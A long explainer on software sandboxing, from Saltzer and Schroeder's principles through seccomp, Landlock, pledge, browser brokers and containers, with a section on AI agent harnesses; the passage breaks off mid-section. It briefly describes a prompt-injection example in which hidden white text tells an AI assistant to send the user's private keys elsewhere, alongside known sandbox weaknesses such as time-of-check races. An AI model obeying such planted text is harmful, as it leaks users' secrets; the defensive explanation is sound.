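# Sandboxing: how untrusted code is confined, from operating systems to AI agents

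## What is a sandbox, and what does it depend on?

In computer security, a sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact, whatever the program tries to do. People use sandboxes when they need to run code they cannot vouch for, such as scripts from a web page, an app from a store, a suspected virus, or a command that a language model has just written. The code may be malicious, but often the danger is a bug that data from an untrusted source can trigger.

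In *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, Maass, Sales and colleagues (2016) reviewed a decade of research from five leading conferences and found no widely accepted definition of a sandbox. They proposed defining it as an "encapsulation mechanism" that imposes a security policy on software components. Niemi's *Survey of Real-World Process Sandboxing* uses a narrower definition, in which the confined programs are untrusted and the sandbox protects the host, meaning the machine they run on and its other programs. It does not protect the confined program from the host, so a cloud customer who distrusts the cloud company needs something else, such as a protected enclave inside the processor. The narrower definition is more useful because it requires a designer to state who needs protection from whom.

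Two sandboxes can fit the same definition and still differ greatly in what they stop. Three design choices account for most of the difference. The boundary is the component that enforces the limits, which can be the operating system's kernel, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), or a language runtime such as a browser's JavaScript engine. The policy is the list of what the confined code may do. The lifetime is how long the environment lasts and what it keeps from one job to the next. Neither definition above mentions lifetime, though it often determines how much an attacker gains from a successful attack.

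### A document converter

Take a program that turns word-processor files into PDFs. A user starts it from the command line on an ordinary Linux machine, with no sandbox.

| | What the job needs | What the converter has by default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | the input file, plus its own libraries and fonts | every file the user can read, including private keys, mail and browser data |
| Writing | the output file and some scratch space | every file the user can change or delete |
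| Network | nothing | any address the machine can reach |
| Other programs | nothing | the right to start any program the user can start, and to stop the user's other programs |
| Inherited settings | a language and a time zone, perhaps | all of the user's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys |
| Computing resources | some memory and a minute of processor time | as much as the account's limits allow |

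The right-hand column lists what a program gets even on a correctly configured machine. The middle column includes more than the input and output files, and a policy that omits the fonts will break the conversion.

Document formats are complicated, and the code that parses them has often contained memory errors. A document built to trigger one can take control of the converter's process, giving the document's creator everything in the right-hand column. The risk of such attacks is one reason to sandbox ordinary office software, and Maass and colleagues list Microsoft Word and Adobe Reader among the programs that have been sandboxed to some degree by their makers.

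Suppose the converter runs on a server and takes uploads from many customers. The operator uses the kernel as the boundary and the middle column as the policy, but must still choose the sandbox's lifetime. If one long-running process handles every upload, a hostile document can take it over and copy pages from all the documents that follow. Giving each upload a fresh process and an empty scratch directory limits the same attack to the attacker's own document, even though the policy is unchanged.

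### Why the converter starts with so much

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and answers programs' requests. Its power over other programs rests on a small amount of circuitry, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) explain with a simplified machine in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A register holds the lowest memory address the running program may use and the number of locations available beyond it. The hardware checks every memory reference against these numbers. An ordinary program that could change them would defeat the scheme, so the register accepts new values only while a "privileged state bit" in the processor is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor program (the kernel, in this example) at an entry point planned in advance.

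The supervisor is now called the kernel, and that instruction developed into the system call, a program's request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or a network connection. Modern processors use page tables instead of the simple machine's two numbers, but they keep the same arrangement, so a process needs system calls to reach almost anything outside its own memory. Course notes from Rutgers University therefore treat the system call interface as the measure of a process's actual power. There are exceptions. Two processes can share memory without further calls once the kernel has set it up, and programs on the same processor can affect one another's timing. Still, a converter that could make no system calls could not open its own input.

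The kernel checks these calls, but the converter can still read private keys because the kernel checks whose process is making the call, and the converter's process belongs to the user. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, a program calling Unix `open()` names a file but presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program. A capability, by contrast, is a reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program has to present one to act.

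Ambient authority has a practical origin. If each file carries a list of who may use it, the names on the list have to remain valid over time. Users are stable enough to list, but processes constantly start and end. Miller and colleagues argue that this pushes list-based systems towards coarse subjects such as user accounts. The coarseness looked harmless when malicious users were seen as the main threat. Niemi describes early Unix as built to deal with such users, with no defence against a malicious or vulnerable program that a trusted user had started.

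### Least privilege and its companions

In the same 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder call the remedy the principle of least privilege. Under this principle, every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For the converter, those are the privileges in the middle column. Saltzer and Schroeder justify the principle primarily as a way to prevent damage from accidents and errors, and much less as a defense against malice. They add that when fewer programs hold a privilege, an auditor has fewer to examine if somebody misuses it.

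Least privilege is one of eight principles in the paper. They grew out of work on Multics, an early multi-user system whose designers took security seriously. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces them to a list of five that Saltzer published in 1974. Several of the other seven principles apply directly to sandboxes.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a policy should state what it permits and refuse everything else, because omissions are then easier to notice. If a list of permissions leaves out a font the converter needs, the converter fails, so somebody notices and fixes the list the same day. Leaving a secret file off a list of prohibitions causes no such failure, so an attacker can read the file without anyone noticing the mistake.

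Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being skeptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier answer. Unix departs from this because its kernel checks permission when a program opens a file and normally does not repeat the check at each later read. A file left open by accident therefore stays readable after the rules are tightened. A launcher can also use this behaviour to confine the converter, by opening the two files the converter needs and then removing the converter's right to open any more.

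Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because ordinary use never exercises the paths an intruder would take and so never reveals the flaws in them. Least common mechanism means minimising what users share, since anything shared is a possible path for information between them. Psychological acceptability means designing controls that people will routinely apply correctly. Sandboxes have a poor record on this last principle. Maass and colleagues conclude that sandboxes are hard to use, that people therefore use them wrongly, and that researchers have largely ignored the problem. One cause, according to Niemi, is that after a programmer has written down what a program does, somebody has to write down again, in a separate policy language, what it is allowed to do.

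Saltzer and Schroeder thought that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They considered the principles most useful as warnings that a design needed another look, and did not present them as guarantees.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The US Air Force had already needed a stricter standard, because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's findings on the problem. The study's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do.

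The panel set three requirements for a mechanism that implements the idea. It must always be invoked, so that no program can reach a file without being checked. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can pass it. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson then applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system running on a Honeywell computer. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, much as a reference monitor would. However, a program had to call the supervisor to read or write a file, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not qualify as the monitor because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000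 instructions, far too many to verify. The system also failed the requirement to resist tampering, since several teams had already broken in. The report made a similar criticism of every other commercial system then on sale.

Today's mainstream kernels do worse by that measure. The Linux source runs to tens of millions of lines. A given machine loads only part of that code, but everything it loads into the kernel runs with full privilege. No one can examine that much code to the standard the panel had in mind, which is largely why people now build sandboxes by either reducing the number of kernel functions that confined code can reach or putting a smaller boundary beneath the kernel. Testing is no substitute for that examination. Anderson observed that every known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system, had so far succeeded, and that even a failed attempt would have left the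 system's security unknown.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the sandbox to hold. An early report for the US Defense Department's computer security programme used the term for "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system" (available online from MITRE, 2024). Later usage also includes hardware and firmware. The term became standard through the Defense Department's evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, which Chokhani (1992) dates to 1983, with a revision in 1985.

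For the converter, the trusted computing base consists of the processor, the kernel, the launcher that applies the policy, and the policy itself. If the design has a broker, a trusted process outside the sandbox that carries out approved operations for the code inside, the trusted computing base includes that too. The converter, its parsing libraries and the document are outside it, so the limits hold however faulty they are. But a hijacked converter can write a PDF that attacks the program used to view it. If the user opens that file outside any sandbox, the attack continues there even though the sandbox enforced its policy correctly.

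### Damage, disclosure and neighbours

People use sandboxes to protect the host from damage, secrets from disclosure, and tenants (customers who share a machine) from one another. A policy that serves one of these goals well may do nothing for the others.

If the converter can read everything and use the network but write only its output file, it can't alter the user's other files, but it can send out the private keys in a single request. If it can instead write anywhere but has no network access, the easiest way to steal the keys is gone, but a hostile document can make it delete or scramble all the user's files. Information can also leak without network access. On the upload server, a hijacked converter that can read a file of passwords can print them into the PDF, which the service then returns to the attacker. The general problem of stopping a program from passing on data it must read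 has been known as the confinement problem since a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson.

Sandboxing has to meet a still higher standard when tenants share a machine, because each tenant has to be satisfied with the kernel, disk and processor that they all use. Tenants can also harm one another without reading or changing any files. Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised release and modification of information. For example, a customer's document could make the converter fill the disk without breaking any rule about who may read what. The operator therefore needs quotas on memory, storage and processor time as well as permissions.

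### From time-sharing to agents

Anderson's panel held that a system not designed for security from the start had little chance of becoming secure through retrofitting. Most sandboxing since then has been retrofitted. Unix became dominant, and designers have spent decades adding mechanisms, one at a time, to reduce the access it gives every process.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960s | Time-sharing systems such as CTSS and Multics let many people use one computer, so their files need protection from one another |
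| 1972 | Anderson's panel describes the reference monitor |
| 1975 | Saltzer and Schroeder publish their eight principles |
| 1979–1982 | Unix gains `chroot`, which changes the directory a process treats as the top of the file system; Niemi gives 1982, but the Unix version he names came out in 1979 |
| 1983 | The first edition of the Orange Book appears |
| 1995 | Java brings downloaded programs into web browsers, inside a language runtime |
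| 1996 | Janus, a Berkeley project, filters the system calls of programs that open downloaded files |
| 2000 | FreeBSD's jails add limits on processes and networking to `chroot` |
| 2002 | Linux gains its first namespace, a private view of part of the system |
| 2007 | Apple ships a sandbox with Mac OS X 10.5 |
| 2008 | Google's Chrome browser launches with its page-rendering code in a sandbox |
| 2013 | Docker makes containers a common way to package software |
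| 2022 | The programmer Simon Willison coins the term "prompt injection" for attacks through the text a language model reads |
| 2024 | Anthropic publishes the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools |
| 2025–2026 | Makers of coding agents ship operating-system sandboxes with their products |

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions and sees their results. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the actions the model chooses.

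On each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool, such as one that runs shell commands. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness parses the call, may check it against a policy or show it to the user for approval, and then executes it. It adds the output to the text the model receives on the next turn. The loop usually ends when the model replies without a tool call. An agent asked to turn a folder of reports into PDFs might list the folder, look for a converter, write a short script, read the error message and try again.

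The kernel treats the script like any other process. If the harness starts it in the usual way, the script runs as the user and has everything listed in the right-hand column of the converter's table. The harness has all of this too, so a designer who confines only the commands leaves the harness inside the trusted computing base.

At first, developers wrote a separate connection between their harness and each outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. The harness connects to the server, requests the list of tools, passes their descriptions to the model, and forwards the model's calls. The server may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. Either way, it is a separate program, often with its own credentials, and a sandbox around the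 agent's shell commands does not confine it.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, one of the reports in the folder might contain white text on a white page that tells any AI assistant to send the user's private keys to a certain web address. The attack is possible because the model receives the harness's standing instructions, the user's request and the report's text as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Saltzer and Schroeder's simple machine had a hardware bit that separated the supervisor from everybody else, but a language model has nothing equivalent. Developers label each passage with its source and train models to take the labels into account. This makes the attack succeed less often, but it is a learned tendency and doesn't enforce the separation. The malformed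 document that hijacks a converter relies on a parser bug, whereas the report can hijack an agent with an ordinary sentence. If the model complies, the harness receives a well-formed tool call, and whether the keys leave the machine depends on what the resulting command can read and which addresses it can reach.

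## How does an operating system restrict a running program?

The kernel gives the document converter all of its user's access, so the kernel is also the natural place to remove most of that access. Since 1979 the developers of Unix, Linux, macOS and Windows have added mechanisms for doing this, usually because the previous one left something unrestricted. Most of the old ones remain, and a modern browser uses several at once.

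### Changing what a program can see

To confine the converter with `chroot`, an operator copies its libraries, its fonts and the input file into a directory. A launcher then calls `chroot` to make that directory the top of the file system for the converter, and starts it. The converter then has no path it can pass to `open()` to reach the user's private keys.

The call changes only the file tree, so the converter can still connect to any network address, stop the user's other programs, and use any file the launcher left open. `chroot` was not originally meant for sandboxing, as Niemi notes, and people found many ways around it. Unix also lets only the superuser (the administrator account with full privileges, also called root) make the call, so a program needs full privileges before it can use `chroot` to restrict itself.

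That condition suited one important program, the OpenSSH remote-login server. Jonathan Anderson's 2017 article *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* describes how Niels Provos and colleagues rebuilt it in 2003, splitting it into a monitor, which kept superuser rights, and child processes that handle the network. Until a user logs in, the child runs under an account called `nobody`, with an empty directory as its root. Jonathan Anderson says this succeeded because the server already ran as the superuser and because the aim was to protect the system from its users, which is what Unix accounts are for. Neither is true of a browser. To use `chroot`, early versions of Chrome on Linux had to include a helper program that ran as the superuser no matter who started it.

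FreeBSD introduced jails in 2000. A jailed process can see only the processes in its own jail and use only the network addresses assigned to that jail. Even a superuser inside the jail has little power over the rest of the machine. Linux later added similar restrictions through namespaces, which containers rely on.

A jail still requires a separate environment, which is clumsy for everyday programs. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) gives the example of a program that should be able to read only the `.txt` files in the user's home directory. Neither `chroot` nor a namespace can enforce that rule, and `chroot` also needs a separate directory tree with its own copy of the shared libraries.

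### Judging each request

Janus, the 1996 Berkeley project, instead examined individual requests through system-call interposition, which means intercepting each call before the kernel acts on it. In the Linux version that Krzyzanowski describes, the user starts a program through a monitor, an ordinary process with a policy file. When the program makes a system call, a small kernel module pauses the call and notifies the monitor. The monitor fetches the call's type and arguments, checks them against the policy, and allows or denies the call. The kernel then carries out the call or returns an error.

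Provos's Systrace, published in 2003, used the same idea, with policies that a person could read. In its policy for a domain-name server, one short line lets the server listen on port 53 and another lets it change to the directory `/namedb`. An operator could write a similar policy for the converter without changing the program or copying any fonts.

A monitor outside the kernel has to keep its own record of information the kernel already tracks. If the converter tries to open `report.doc`, its current directory determines which file that is, so the monitor must track every change of directory. It must also track open files, which a process can duplicate under new numbers or pass to another process. The monitor also has no way to tell whether a call it approved succeeded. Wherever its record differs from the kernel's, it may check a different request from the one the kernel will carry out.

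### Time of check and time of use

Even a monitor with a perfect record can approve a call that then opens a different file. A program that calls `open()` passes the kernel the memory address of the file name, not the name itself. Suppose the monitor reads `/uploads/42/report.doc` at that address and approves the call. The kernel then reads the name again from the same address. Between the two reads, a second thread of the converter, running in the same memory, can overwrite the name, and the kernel opens the file with the new name.

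Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Robert Watson demonstrated it against system-call wrappers in 2007. A designer can fix this form of the problem by copying the name to memory the program cannot access and having the kernel use the copy.

Copying does not fix a deeper form of the problem, in which a path stays the same but comes to refer to a different file. To find `/home/jon/foo.txt`, the kernel looks up the root directory, then `home`, then `jon`, then the file. Another process can move a directory or replace a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) during this lookup. Jonathan Anderson describes a path as "a list of instructions, not a name." He regards the weakness as a limit of the whole approach, because the check and the action are separate events that no patch can join. OpenBSD removed Systrace in 2016.

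The sound alternative is to check inside the kernel, once it has found the actual file. Linux has had hooks for this, called Linux Security Modules, since the early 2000s, and FreeBSD and macOS have a counterpart in the TrustedBSD framework. The first systems to use the Linux hooks, such as SELinux and AppArmor, were for administrators. They did not help programmers who wanted to restrict their own software, because they require superuser rights and a policy separate from the program. Jonathan Anderson found that confining Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, took thousands of lines of SELinux policy.

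### Seccomp

Seccomp, short for secure computing, was added to Linux in 2005 and was at first very strict. Its author, Andrea Arcangeli, wanted people to be able to rent out processor time to strangers. A process that enters strict mode can only read and write files it already has open, return from a signal handler, and exit. If it makes any other system call, the kernel kills it. The kernel doesn't have to check file names, so a program can't get around the restriction by changing a name between the check and its use.

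Very few programs can work like that. The converter could open its two files first, but the kernel would kill it the first time a large document required more memory, since requesting memory also takes a system call. Chrome's developers tried to use strict mode anyway, and needed over a thousand lines of security-critical assembly code to forward system calls from the confined process to a trusted one.

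They also asked for something more flexible. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected in 2011 that security features of this kind go unused or become "a maintenance nightmare", but programmable filters entered the kernel in 2012. A filter is a small program in a simple bytecode called BPF, which the kernel runs at every system call. Its input is a fixed record:

- the number of the system call
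- a code for the processor architecture, since the same number can mean different calls on different architectures
- the address of the instruction that made the call
- the call's six arguments, as plain numbers

The kernel permits the call, returns an error, kills the process, or takes another action, depending on the filter's result. A process cannot remove a filter it has installed, and any program it starts inherits the filter.

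Some rules need only plain numbers. An open file has a number, its descriptor, so a filter can permit writing to descriptor 1 (standard output) and to nothing else. For `open()`, however, the argument is the address where the file name is stored, something like 140,732,000,000,000, and the filter cannot read what is there. The kernel's developers chose this limit because a filter that cannot follow pointers avoids the time-of-check problem, as *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains in the Linux kernel documentation. As a result, a filter can't decide by file name. If it permits `openat`, the modern form of `open`, the converter can open every file the user can, and if it forbids `openat`, the converter can open none.

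Jonathan Anderson points out that system calls overlap, so a filter that forbids `open` but permits `openat` still lets a program open files. Filters also keep no state between calls, so they cannot express a rule such as "start one other program, once".

According to the same Linux kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". The developers intend it to reduce the part of the kernel that a program can reach, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a system call they can't make. They expect sandbox builders to combine it with a mechanism that controls file access, such as a broker, which opens files on the program's behalf, or, more recently, Landlock.

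### Landlock

Landlock entered Linux in 2021. It checks access at the security-module hooks, where the kernel has the actual file, and any process can use it without special rights. Salaün, who created Landlock, describes its purpose in the kernel's own guide, *Landlock* (2026), as restricting ambient rights. Jonathan Anderson wrote in 2017 that an effective sandbox on Linux required superuser rights. Landlock removed that requirement, at least for files.

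A process confines itself with Landlock in three steps. First, it creates a ruleset listing the kinds of access to control, such as reading, writing, deleting and executing, all of which are then forbidden by default. Next, it adds exceptions, each of which permits some kinds of access beneath one directory, which the process identifies by opening it. Finally, it asks the kernel to permanently enforce the ruleset on itself and every process it starts. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) states that Landlock can only add restrictions to those already in force, so even a malicious program can safely be allowed to use it.

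Files that are already open when the sandbox takes effect stay usable, so a launcher can give a program access to them this way, deliberately or by mistake. Network rules filter by port number, so the rule in Salaün's example, which permits connections to port 443, allows encrypted web traffic to any server, including an attacker's. Each kernel release may support more kinds of restriction than the one before, so a program has to check which ones are available and leave out the rest. The same program can therefore run with a weaker sandbox on a machine with an older kernel, without any visible sign.

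### A policy for the converter

With these parts, the upload server's operator can write the middle column of the converter's table as a policy:

```
Launcher:
    keep only language and time zone in the environment
    open the uploaded file for reading and the PDF for writing
    close every other descriptor
    Landlock: read            system libraries, fonts, font settings
              read and write  /scratch/job-42
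              TCP             no ports
    start the converter

Converter, after loading its libraries and before parsing:
    seccomp:  permit  read, write, lseek, close, openat, fstat,
                      mmap, munmap, brk, futex, rt_sigreturn, exit_group
              anything else ends the process
```

A real list of system calls would be longer, but the filter and Landlock would divide the work in the same way. The filter permits `openat`, and Landlock's rules determine which files that call can reach. The filter leaves out `socket`, so the converter cannot make new connections of any kind, including those that Landlock's TCP rule does not cover. It also leaves out `kill` and `execve`, so the converter cannot stop or start other programs. The filter comes last because the launcher needs `execve` to start the converter. For a program that nobody can modify, Niemi describes how minijail,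 a Google sandboxing tool, loads a small library into the program to apply the filter just before its main function runs.

The first draft of such a policy is nearly always too strict. If the converter saves its work under a temporary name and renames it when finished, it fails at the last step because `rename` is not on the list. If the operator forgets to allow a fonts directory, the converter keeps running with a substitute font, and a customer complains about the layout. A C library update can also break the policy, because the new version may use a different system call for the same job.

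Alhindi and Hallett (2025) saw this happen in *Playing in the Sandbox*, when they asked seven developers to confine a small monitoring program with seccomp. Two left `exit_group` off their lists of allowed system calls. The program needed it only when something had gone wrong, so an ordinary error would have looked like a security violation. One developer built his list by recording the system calls of a short test run, during which the program never renamed its log file. His version ran well for several rounds, then stopped when the log grew large enough for the program to rename it.

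### Pledge and unveil

OpenBSD's developers decided that application programmers should not have to think in system calls. Their `pledge`, which shipped in 2016, sorts the calls into named groups called promises. A program that promises `stdio` and `rpath` can do ordinary input and output and can read files, and the kernel kills it if it tries anything else. In 2018 they added `unveil`, which limits a program to listed paths with permission to read, write, execute or create. The core of the converter's policy becomes three lines:

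```
unveil("/usr/local/share/fonts", "r");
unveil("/scratch/job-42", "rwc");
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath", NULL);
```

The groups are broad. In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) found that `stdio` alone covered 69 system calls. They also compared two sandboxes for `arping`, a network testing tool. The OpenBSD version used `stdio` and one other promise, while the Linux version permitted nine system calls and checked the arguments of several.

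Jonathan Anderson's article criticized `pledge` because a promise to write files covered every file the user could write. That criticism is weaker now because `unveil` was added after the article. His main objection was that a process still allowed to start other programs can escape its restrictions by starting one. Seccomp and Landlock prevent this because the new program inherits the restrictions. Since 2018, `pledge` has accepted a second list of promises for programs started later, but a developer has to supply it.

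The developer of `gmid`, a small server that can also run scripts, found it useful that `pledge` restrictions need not carry over to the programs a process starts. Under seccomp, any script would have inherited the server's tight restrictions and might have failed, so he split the server into two processes and left the one that starts scripts unconfined. On OpenBSD he could confine both. Alhindi and Hallett count this as an advantage of `pledge`, and it is convenient when the program is trusted and only its input is dangerous. If the program itself may be hostile, the programs it starts must inherit its restrictions by default.

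### macOS and Windows

Apple's sandbox, originally called Seatbelt, appeared in 2007. A profile written in a small language lists what a process may do, such as "deny everything, then allow reading under this directory". A library function compiles the profile and passes it to the kernel, which applies it at the TrustedBSD hooks and so avoids the races that made Janus insecure. In 2011 Apple added a simpler layer, App Sandbox, in which developers declare entitlements such as using the camera or making network connections. The entitlements are part of the app's signed file, so nobody can alter them unnoticed. Sandboxing is mandatory for iOS apps and for Mac apps in Apple's store, but optional for other Mac software. Apple has deprecated the public interfaces for custom profiles but still uses such profiles for its own system services. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code also use them,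 through the deprecated command-line tool.

Windows gives every process an access token, which lists the identities of its user and the user's groups. When the process tries to open an object, Windows compares the token with the object's permission list. A program can make a weakened copy of its own token, called a restricted token, and start another process with it. The copy can have fewer privileges and an extra list of identities. Windows then makes each check twice, once with the ordinary identities and once with the extra list, and grants access only if both succeed. If the identities on the extra list have access to very little, the new process can open almost nothing. But a token restricts access only to objects that have permission lists. Files on a memory stick in the old FAT format have none, and a restricted token has no setting for the network.

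Windows 8 introduced AppContainer, a sandbox for apps, in 2012. A process in an AppContainer has an identity that combines the user and the app, so it does not inherit the user's access to files. It also gets a private view of the file system, the settings registry and the kernel's named objects. Its network access depends on permissions declared in the app's package, such as `internetClient`. Microsoft must approve the use of a few sensitive permissions, such as observing the user's keystrokes, before the app can enter its store.

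| Mechanism | Who can apply it | What it can decide | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chroot` | the superuser | which file tree a process sees | still present, as one part of larger sandboxes |
| FreeBSD jails | the superuser | file tree, visible processes, network addresses | still part of FreeBSD |
| seccomp filters | any process, for itself | system calls and their numeric arguments | Linux kernel documentation for version 7.1 gives the same limits |
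| Landlock | any process, for itself | access beneath directories, TCP ports | still gaining new kinds of restriction |
| `pledge` and `unveil` | any process, for itself | groups of system calls, paths | OpenBSD only |
| Apple's sandbox | the developer or a launcher | files, network, messages between processes | entitlements supported, custom profiles deprecated |
| AppContainer | the developer or a launcher | files, registry, network, devices | the basis of Windows app packages |

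### The browser's broker

A browser has the same problem as the converter, on a larger scale. It parses pages, images, fonts and video from untrusted sources, but it also has to save downloads, use the camera and remember passwords. Chromium handles this by splitting the browser in the same way as OpenSSH. Renderer processes parse the content and run the page's scripts, with almost no access to the machine. The browser process runs with the user's normal rights and acts as the broker.

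On Linux, Chromium uses namespaces and an empty root directory to block the renderer's access to files and the network, and a seccomp filter to limit the system calls it can make. On a Mac, Chromium uses Seatbelt profiles. On Windows, the broker starts each renderer with a heavily restricted token. A process with only that token could not load its own libraries, so the renderer also starts with a stronger temporary token, which it gives up before it handles any web content.

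When a page asks the user to attach a photograph, the renderer sends the broker a message. The broker displays the file dialog, the user picks a file, and the broker gives the renderer access to only that file, so the renderer never has to name a path. A broker that accepts file names can avoid the simple time-of-check problem by making its own copy of the name, checking the copy, using it to open the file, and returning the open descriptor. The broker must also guard against directories and links that change between the check and the opening, most simply by preventing the confined process from writing to any directory from which the broker opens files.

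This design still relies on the broker to check requests correctly. Any message to the broker may come from a renderer that an attacker controls, so every kind of request it accepts is a possible way out of the sandbox, and a mistake in one check can let the attacker act with the user's full rights. An attacker who controls a renderer can also use whatever the page itself could use, including the user's login to that site. Since 2018, Chrome on desktop computers has by default put different sites in different renderers, so that a hostile page does not share a process with the user's banking site.

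All this takes a lot of engineering, though Linux has since made part of it easier. Since 2019, a seccomp filter has been able to pause a system call while a supervising process decides what to do with it. But if the supervisor reads a file name from the program's memory and then lets the original call continue, it has the same race condition as Janus, because the program can change the name after the supervisor reads it. To avoid this, the supervisor has to perform the operation itself, as a broker would.

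### How developers fare

Few programs use these mechanisms directly. In 2023, Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of every package they could download for four operating systems.

| System | Packages that call a sandboxing interface | Processes confined just after start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux | 0.68% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora Linux | 0.62% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 1.48% | 33 of 36 |
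| FreeBSD | 0.14% | 3 of 47 |

The package percentages are rough because some packages contain only documentation, and 97 of Debian's 406 sandboxed packages were versions of Firefox. Many more packages depend on a sandboxed one, but they may only call OpenSSH occasionally. The start-up figures are more informative because they cover software that each project chooses to run on every machine. OpenBSD's developers have confined nearly all of their start-up software. No package used Landlock except to test or demonstrate it, but Landlock had been released only two years earlier.

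Ease of use probably explains part of OpenBSD's lead. The `gmid` server needed 549 lines of code for seccomp, 96 for `pledge` and `unveil`, and 28 for Capsicum, FreeBSD's mechanism. BSD.lv's *DevSecFlops* (2025), a practitioner's comparison, measured the length of the manuals a developer has to read and of the code for a minimal sandbox. Seccomp's reference material was about seven times as long as that for the OpenBSD and FreeBSD mechanisms, and the seccomp files in OpenSSH also needed considerably more upkeep. Length is a crude measure, since seccomp can express finer rules and a short policy may permit too much. Jonathan Anderson judged `pledge` simple and superficial and preferred Capsicum, which he had helped to design. Niemi, who tried most of the Linux tools, found Landlock and minijail relatively convenient and SELinux the hardest. But culture matters as well as convenience, since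 FreeBSD has the lowest share of sandboxed packages even though Capsicum took the fewest lines in `gmid`.

In the 2025 trial, Alhindi and Hallett gave each of the seven developers, all with some experience of seccomp, an hour to confine a 115-line C program that checked a remote port and kept a log. Six succeeded. The researchers had expected similar filters because the program was so simple, but all six were different, listing between 9 and 27 system calls. Two developers had copied every call that a tracing tool recorded, including those the program makes only while starting up, which left an attacker able to run other programs. One of these two had asked ChatGPT to write the filter, and he took the longest of the six.

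Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven participants are too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen, but their results show how a competent developer can misjudge a working filter. One participant said that an attacker "can't do much with open itself". His filter allowed the program to open, write and rename files without restricting which ones, so a hijacked program could have overwritten anything its user could change. Landlock could have prevented this. Opening the files in advance could have too, but no participant restructured the program to do so. When asked to design an ideal sandbox, some participants wanted `pledge`-like groups instead of system calls, and many wanted to put the dangerous code in a container.

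## What do containers and virtual machines add?

A container packages the kernel restrictions described so far. A developer who runs the document converter in one doesn't have to choose which system calls to allow or copy fonts into an empty directory, because the container software applies a ready-made policy and supplies the files the converter needs. A virtual machine gives the converter its own kernel and puts a different boundary beneath that kernel. Several newer designs fall between the two.

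### What a container consists of

Linux has no single feature called a container. Container software builds one from namespaces, control groups and filters.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's blog post, lists eight kinds: process numbers, mounted file systems, network interfaces, user accounts, host names, communication between processes, control groups and clocks. In its own process namespace, the converter cannot stop a process outside because it has no number to identify it by. In its own user namespace, the converter can be the superuser inside the container but have almost no rights outside. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019), a history of containers and virtual machines, notes that user namespaces have had a series of flaws of their own. User namespaces let ordinary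 users reach parts of the kernel that were written on the assumption that only the superuser would reach them.

Control groups limit how much memory, processor time, and disk and network traffic a group of processes can use, which provides the quotas the upload server needs. MIT's *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes them as important against denial of service but not a security boundary. The quotas don't restrict which system calls a process can make.

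The filters are seccomp and usually a set of access rules for AppArmor or SELinux. By default, Docker blocks 44 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls, according to *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020). The list is short because Docker has to run arbitrary software, and a stricter default would break some of it. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls, while a trivial program needs 15.

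People also use "container" to mean a standard image that packages a program with its libraries and settings. The image doesn't determine the boundary around the program, since an operator can run the same image as an ordinary container, under gVisor, or in a virtual machine.

### Flaws in the shared kernel and the launcher

Ordinary containers on the same machine share a kernel, so one exploitable flaw in it can expose all of them. Filters help only if they block the call that contains the flaw. *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, an engineering post from the hosting company Fly.io, gives the example of `waitid`, which a process uses to learn that its child has finished. The call looks harmless, so hardly any policy would have blocked it. But when kernel developers reorganized how Linux checks memory addresses, they missed this call, and ordinary programs could then corrupt the kernel's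 memory.

The program that sets up the container has to be correct too. In January 2024, researchers disclosed that runc, the standard launcher, could leave a descriptor for the host's files open when it handed control to the container. The open descriptor gave the container a way around its namespaces, even though they were working as designed. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025, which shayon.dev attributes to races during mounting, a problem related to the time-of-check flaw that undermined Janus. Operators therefore have to patch the launcher as promptly as the kernel.

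Operators also weaken their own containers. A second sandbox inside a container may need an extra privilege, which a developer may grant by starting the container with Docker's `--privileged` option. That option also removes the seccomp filter and the limits on devices, so the two layers together can be weaker than one default container.

### One request in four designs

Suppose the converter on the upload server asks to open `/scratch/job-42/report.doc` and read the first 4,096 bytes.

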